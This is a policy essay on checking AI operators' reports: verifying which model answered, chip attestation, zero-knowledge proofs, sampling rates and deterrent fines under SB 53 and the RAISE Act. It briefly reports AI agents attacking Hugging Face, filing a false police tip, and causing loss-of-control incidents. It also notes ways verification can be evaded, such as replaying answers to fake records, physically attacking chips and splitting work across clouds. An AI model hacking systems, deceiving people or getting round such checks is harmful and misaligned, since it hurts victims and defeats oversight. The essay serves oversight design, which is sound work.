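A steward's register entry lists the model version its agent runs on, but a company could substitute a cheaper version, perhaps by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that sold access to the same model, Kimi K2. Some companies' versions matched the reference version's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time.

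A language model picks each token partly at random, and rounding differs between machines, so an inspector who repeats a request may get a different answer even if the company ran the model correctly. In DiFR, the company and the inspector use the same random seed, the number that determines the random part of each pick. The inspector feeds the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks, token by token, whether that copy would have picked the same token. When both sides run the model correctly, more than 98% of tokens match.

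With 300 tokens, about a few paragraphs of text, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from one compressed to save memory, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Some smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, the standard method could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the inspector's chips differed from the company's.

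The company only has to use an agreed seed and keep the answers, which takes almost no extra work. The inspector needs a trusted copy of the model, which is easy to get if anybody can download the model. For a closed model, the developer would have to let the inspector use a copy on a secured machine.

A faster variant compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect the compressed model with only two tokens. But it cannot prove that the proper model produced an answer, because a company could produce the answer by other means, run it through that model afterwards and submit the resulting record.

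### Statements signed by a chip

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's AI chips. Each chip leaves the factory with its own secret key. When it starts, it combines this key with measurements of its built-in software to create a second key, which it uses to sign a report. The inspector's software checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the report also contains a random number from whoever requested it, so the steward cannot pass off an old report as new.

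Google already uses this in its Private AI Compute service, where a machine receives its credentials only after its report matches Google's reference values, according to the technology firm noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A government could ask for similar reports from the machine that seals a steward's logs, which would make it harder to feed the sealing software false entries.

A company that owns its chips can also take them apart. Shavit writes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, and Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protections it promises for its H100 chip. Most such attacks leave visible damage, so Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a sample of chips. Attestation is more reliable when the steward rents its machines, because the cloud company keeps the steward out of the building. The inspector always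 has to trust the chipmaker, and with rented machines also has to trust the cloud company. A foreign government might not trust an American company in either role.

Scale also limits the technique. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) considered it better suited to limited tasks on one chip than to a full frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes extending it by having trusted software on every chip log the work and sign a certificate, which inspectors would later test on a separate computer. Even a perfect certificate would not describe an agent's abilities, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that a regulator needs to know more than that an agent runs on verified hardware.

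### Proving a claim without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. The company first files a fingerprint of its model. When the model answers a request, the company converts the calculation into equations and proves that it has values that satisfy them all. The inspector can then confirm that the fingerprinted model gave the answer without seeing the model.

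The proof can be short because the company doesn't have to show every step. Much of a language model's computation is adding up long lists of products. In one common method, the inspector sends the company random challenges, each halving the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds, and a company that lied about the total would almost certainly fail one of them.

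The company does most of the computing, since a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. In their review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that a system called zkLLM takes almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which proves whole answers. It handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a 500-word answer would take roughly four minutes to prove. The inspector can check the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds.

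In August 2026, the start-up Attestable reported a speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a model about 250 times as large as that GPT-2. noze points out that the system handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of what the model can normally take in, and rounds many of the model's calculations to whole numbers. Attestable had not named its proof method, so outsiders could not examine the method's security. A regulator should not rely on any proof until outsiders can examine the security of the method behind it.

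Accepting less certainty can make proofs much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method recorded fingerprints of the calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then proved only a sample of it. But that proof includes some of the model's weights, which a developer may not want to reveal.

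Training is harder to prove than a single answer. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of further training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove. Proving a fact about the finished model is faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a model does on inputs that an auditor chooses, in 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof would support a capability statement but would not show what data the developer used.

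Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that even frontier runs can be verified this way. In their 2026 design, the developer commits to its data and training procedure in advance and seals intermediate results during the run. An independent device records the traffic between machines, and the inspector asks for proofs of randomly chosen steps. The design also includes a running total of operations, so the developer could prove that a run stayed below a limit.

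Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this design to add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, far below an earlier estimate that proving training would cost 500,000 times as much as the training itself. They expect it to be ready for a first deployment in about 36 months. But nobody has built the system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, both of which are common in frontier AI. A legislature would therefore be unwise to set a deadline that depends on the 36-month estimate.

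Some claims depend on facts outside the computer. Suppose the wholesaler wants to prove that its agent chose the cheapest supplier without revealing the suppliers' prices. The proof can confirm that the agent compared the numbers correctly, but not that the suppliers offered those prices. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can cover every calculation that relies on answers from outside sources. A proof becomes possible if the source signs each answer, so the suppliers would have to sign their quotes.

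### What a government could use now

A government can already use sealed logs for every steward, and compute accounts as a rough check on the largest ones. Whether it can use the other methods depends on the size of the model and the access an inspector can get.

| Method | Largest use or test described here | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | 80 million events | Usable now |
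| Compute accounting | Whole data centres | Usable now, with large errors |
| Checking which model answered | 30 billion parameters | Usable now if the inspector can run the model |
| Hardware attestation | Commercial cloud services | Usable now for limited tasks, but not for whole frontier training runs |
| Re-running training segments | 2 billion parameters | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | 31 billion parameters | Prototype |
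| Zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run | None | Design only |

### Secrecy, cost and stewards who rent

Several of these checks require access to the weights and training data, and developers will object because these are their most valuable secrets. As in an audit, the inspector can replay segments on the developer's premises and take away only the result. The developer can also submit cryptographic fingerprints of its data and model now, then use zero-knowledge proofs to answer specific questions later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this approach, which is called ZkAudit.

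If a log entry contains only a supplier's name and a price, someone who has its fingerprint could work out the price by trying likely ones until one matched. The steward's software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint.

The objection about cost is stronger. If a training run costs $100 million, a 19% slowdown like the one Liu and Sharma measured would add as much as $19 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that computing the seals alone would cost $0.5 million to $1.5 million for a run of that size. Each checkpoint, or saved copy, of a model with 405 billion parameters would take up 810 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints would need 81 terabytes, which is modest for a frontier developer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that keeping fewer checkpoints saves storage but requires an inspector to recompute more steps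 to reach the segment in question. A government could require sealed checkpoints from every frontier developer and replay segments only occasionally, or when the compute accounts contain discrepancies.

The wholesaler could not do most of this. It owns no AI chips, has never trained a model and cannot see the weights of the one it rents. Those duties should fall on the companies that have the evidence. The developer can sign each answer with the model version that produced it, and the cloud company can count the chips and hours that each customer uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that a customer could avoid detection by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so the cloud companies would need a way to combine their figures. For the wholesaler, one total a year would be enough.

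The wholesaler would still have to keep and seal its own log, but ordinary software could do both automatically once someone turned logging on. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent AI models, does not log requests and answers by default. A steward who never changed that setting might have little to seal. A stewardship law could require such services to turn logging on for every registered agent.

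People who run a downloaded model on a home computer have no cloud company to record their computing hours, and their chips may not support attestation. Shavit's monitoring plan deliberately excludes personal computers because policing them would mean watching private citizens. To check those stewards' reports, a government would have only the sealed log, bank records and complaints from people the agent had dealt with.

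## Setting inspection rates and penalties

A government cannot examine every record of every steward, so it has to decide how many to check and how heavily to punish a steward whose report turns out to be false or incomplete. The two decisions depend on each other, because a steward who expects few inspections has a reason to be honest only if the penalty is large.

### How many records to check

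Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when a plant holds thousands of containers and they have time to measure only some of them. Their sampling rule starts from the number of false items they are unwilling to miss. Suppose a list has *N* items, of which *d* are false, and an inspector picks *n* at random. The chance of missing any particular false item is 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If *b* is the largest chance of missing them all that the inspector will accept, the sample needs to be about

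*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

For 95% confidence, *b* is 0.05. The table applies the rule to 10,000 records and assumes that an auditor checks 500 in eight hours.

| False records among 10,000 | Records to check | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 580 | 9 hours |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 41 hours |
| 1 | 9,500 | 152 hours |

The sample size depends mainly on the share of records that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of records. If 0.5% were false, the inspector would need to check about 580 records from a list of ten thousand and about 600 from a list of a million. A busy agent therefore takes little more work to inspect than a quiet one, as long as the government is looking for a pattern of false records and not a single one, which a random sample is likely to miss.

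The IAEA chooses *d* by asking how much missing material would matter. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kilograms, so if each container holds 2 kilograms, a country would have to empty four of them and *d* is 4. A government could treat the wholesaler's 46,000 quarterly payments the same way. If it wants to catch any falsification that adds up to $10,000, it could check every payment above $100, perhaps 1,000 of them, and sample the rest. Hiding $10,000 in payments of $100 or less would take at least 100 payments, so the inspector would need to sample about 1,330 of the remaining 45,000. The inspector should use the bank's figures to decide which payments are above $100, because the steward might have reported a $9,000 payment as $90.

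The rule also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, they must divide the sample size by 0.8, which raises it from 580 to about 730. The rate could be much lower for long transcripts of an agent's work, where a false record may look ordinary.

Above all, the sample has to come from a list that the steward did not write, such as the bank's list of 46,310 payments in the earlier example. The steward's own report omits the twenty payments to the undeclared cloud account, so no sample drawn from it could include them. A random sample of about 6,440 payments from the bank's list would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

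For payments, software can compare the two lists in full. Sampling is more useful for checks that take a person's time, such as reading a transcript or phoning a supplier. An inspector could pick random minutes from the cloud company's record of when the agent was running, then ask the steward for the log of those minutes.

### The chance of getting caught

A steward tempted to hide a problem will care about the overall chance of discovery, which also depends on how often inspectors come. If the government inspects one steward in five each year, and an inspection has a 95% chance of finding the problem, inspectors have a 19% chance of discovering it that year. If employees, customers or affected websites would independently expose 40% of such cases, the combined chance is 1 − 0.81 × 0.60, or about 51%.

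To reach 51% through inspections alone, the government would have to inspect more than half of all stewards every year. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders somewhere to complain may therefore be cheaper than hiring inspectors.

A steward has a financial reason to report honestly when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from hiding an incident. If hiding an incident saves the steward $50,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $200,000. This assumes that the steward decides rationally and estimates the chance of detection correctly. A manager who is sure that nobody will find out may hide the incident whatever the penalty.

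### Whom to inspect

Robert Townsend studied a similar problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a borrower knows how much a project has earned, but the lender must pay for an audit to find out. The best simple contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only borrowers who claim they can't pay it. Auditing the others would waste money, since borrowers gain nothing by overstating their earnings. Townsend also showed that auditing a random share of the claims can be cheaper than auditing all of them.

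A steward saves money by reporting no incidents. Townsend's reasoning therefore suggests that a government should inspect stewards who report nothing more often than those who report an incident, though officials will naturally be drawn to the reported incidents. His reasoning doesn't fit this case perfectly, because a steward can admit a small incident to distract from a large one, so stewards who report incidents should still face some random checks.

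Inspection games, which Melvin Dresher analysed for arms control in 1962, also account for the inspector's incentives. If inspectors check everyone, stewards stay honest and the checks find nothing, so the government is tempted to cut them. Once it does, stewards have a reason to hide things again. In the simplest version of the game, stewards end up cheating occasionally and the government inspects occasionally. In that version, a higher fine leads the government to inspect less and does not reduce cheating.

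Michael Maschler proposed a solution in 1966, in which the inspector announces an inspection rate in advance and sticks to it. If an inspection always detects a hidden problem, the rate needed to deter hiding is just above the gain from hiding divided by the penalty. With a gain of $50,000 and a penalty of $1 million, inspecting slightly more than 5% of stewards would be enough. The legislature would have to keep paying for inspections that usually find nothing, so the inspection budget should not depend on each year's results.

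### Whether the existing fines are large enough

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The maximum under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $769 million a week. This example assumes that disclosing a serious incident would cost the company 1% of one week's revenue, about $7.7 million, in lost customers and staff time. Nobody has measured this cost, so the 1% is only for illustration. If a concealed incident has a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty has to exceed about $15.4 million to make concealment more expensive on average than disclosure.

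The maximum fines for a single violation in California ($1 million) and New York ($3 million) are far too small. Both are less than the $7.7 million that OpenAI would save, so they would fail even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum passes easily. Three per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue, at its third-quarter pace, is $1.2 billion, which would be enough even with a detection chance below 1%. The Act uses the previous year's turnover, which is lower for a company growing this fast, but a third of $1.2 billion would still pass.

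The answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Penalty must exceed | California, $1 million | New York, $3 million (repeat violation) | EU, 3% of turnover or €15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs $7.7 million; 50% chance of detection | $15.4 million | Too small | Too small | Enough |
| The same cost; 10% chance of detection | $77 million | Too small | Too small | Enough |
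| The same cost and 50% chance, but a company that is caught also bears the cost of disclosure | $7.7 million | Too small | Too small | Enough |
| Disclosure costs only $400,000 in legal and staff time; 50% chance | $0.8 million | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Disclosure delays a product and costs a full week's revenue; 50% chance | $1.5 billion | Too small | Too small | Too small |
| A developer with $500 million in annual revenue loses 1% of a week's revenue; 50% chance | $0.2 million | Enough | Enough | Enough |

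A fine with a fixed maximum deters the largest companies least. If disclosure costs a company 1% of a week's revenue and the chance of detection is 50%, a $1 million fine stops deterring companies once their annual revenue passes $2.6 billion. For a $3 million fine, the threshold is $7.8 billion. A fine set as a share of revenue avoids this problem.

Fines for several violations could also add up. If a state fined a company separately for each incident in a series that one disclosure would have covered, the total would pass $15.4 million after 16 violations in California or six in New York.

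Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties that O'Melveny and EconoTimes describe apply to large developers. A small developer that hides an incident therefore appears to risk no fine under either act. A stewardship law should set a penalty for breaching each duty, even if a small firm would pay only a few thousand dollars.

### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

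The chance of a fine also depends on whether anyone brings a case. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, although the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of violating the act.

The first accusation, made in February, concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The company's safety framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and the watchdog group said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and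 that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Developers write their own frameworks, so a company benefits from vague wording in a dispute like this one. A regulator would have to show that the company's reading was unreasonable.

The group's September accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a new framework in which it promised to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the documents for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the later models under a different internal framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. The company said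 it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its own framework. If it assigned them privately, the dispute is about whether it had to publish them. An official could find out which is true by sending one letter. Fines for three violations would total at most $3 million, and the act scales the fine to the severity of the violation.

The most serious incident of the year, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, led to no case under SB 53's reporting rule. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the paper that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

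In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

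California turned to older, more general laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither claim requires a "critical safety incident", so the state doesn't have to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of one.

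California, like New York, is adding staff who could make detection more likely. Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

### Liability and reputation

Lawsuits can cost a company far more than the fines in the AI acts. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. By that count, a false statement about safety that misled 6,200 customers could cost up to $15.5 million.

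Other plaintiffs have used general laws. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and many of their claims resembled those that states had recently settled with Meta. Private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so an injured hospital would have to rely on other law.

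Liability and reputation encourage honest reporting only if hiding an incident costs a company more than disclosing it. If customers' reaction to a cover-up would cost OpenAI 5% of a week's revenue, the company would lose about $38 million when caught, and that threat would be enough to encourage honest reporting without any fine. If customers reacted just as badly to an honest disclosure, concern for its reputation would give the company another reason to hide incidents.

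### Daily fines, suspension and loss of stewardship

A one-time fine gives a steward who has missed the deadline little reason to report afterwards, because the fine is the same on day 4 as on day 400. A daily fine keeps rising until the steward files. New York's AI office can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, or $365,000 a year. A daily fine would have to be about $214,000 to reach $15.4 million for an incident that a company hid for 72 days.

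Daily fines can also discourage confession. A steward who has hidden something for 300 days would owe 300 days of fines if they confessed, so they might keep hiding it. The government should forgive most of the accumulated fines if the steward comes forward before anyone asks.

Suspending an AI hurts a large company much more than a fine does. A week without sales would cost OpenAI $769 million, so even a 1% chance of that loss would roughly match the assumed gain from hiding. But hospitals and schools would lose the service too, and companies may doubt that officials would carry out a suspension. A narrower suspension is more believable. The government could stop a steward from adding copies, raising spending limits or moving to a new model until it corrects its reports.

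A government could also remove a steward, much as a court removes a guardian. This suits small stewards who cannot pay a large fine. Suppose the wholesaler could save $20,000 by hiding an incident, and the chance of detection was 5%. A fine would have to exceed $400,000 to deter it, which might bankrupt the business. A two-year ban on running agents might deter the wholesaler without bankrupting it. Automatic comparison with bank records might be better still. If it raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine just above $40,000 would be enough.

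Loss of stewardship is much harder to use against a frontier developer, because few other companies could take over its models. A government should use it against such a developer only after fines and narrower suspensions have failed.

### Leniency for stewards who report

Harsh punishment for an incident can discourage companies from reporting it. Suppose a company faces a $10 million fine for an agent's break-in, whether or not the company is the one to reveal it, and disclosure would cost another $7.7 million. Reporting would then cost $17.7 million. If the company stays silent, it has a 50% chance of paying the $10 million fine plus any separate fine for concealment, so its average cost is $5 million plus half the concealment fine. For silence to cost more on average than reporting, the concealment fine must exceed $25.4 million, compared with $15.4 million if there were no fine for the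 break-in.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, proposes a solution in which someone who reports their own violation pays slightly less than the average penalty they would face by staying silent. In this example, the company would pay just under $5 million for a break-in that it reported. The necessary concealment fine then falls back to about $15.4 million, and the company still has nearly the same reason to prevent break-ins. The government also saves the cost of investigating those who confess.

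Full immunity would lower the necessary concealment fine to $5.4 million, but a careless company would then pay no fine for the break-in. A partial discount is better for serious incidents, while full immunity makes sense for minor ones, as with the aviation reports described earlier.

In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General used the company's own count of loss-of-control incidents against it. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. But a company that withheld details of the incidents, as California alleges OpenAI did, would not deserve a discount for full disclosure.

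Anthropic's voluntary disclosure of the false tip in Philadelphia is a clearer example. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cited the tip in their November lawsuit. They asked for an injunction, so Anthropic would not directly owe damages, but a company that had kept a similar incident secret would not have faced the allegation.

A stewardship law should therefore set out in advance the discount on fines for stewards who report their own violations. To qualify, a steward would have to report within the deadline and before an investigator or victim raised the matter, then hand over the logs and notify the people affected. Deliberate or repeated violations would not qualify. Victims should keep their right to compensation, though the law could stop them from using the report itself as evidence of fault, as long as they could still prove the facts from logs and witnesses.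 States would also have to honour one another's discounts, because otherwise a company that New York had treated leniently could face the full fine in California.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered such discounts for decades. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Companies that never expect an inspection have little reason to report violations in exchange for a lower fine, so a government that offers a discount still has to pay for inspections.
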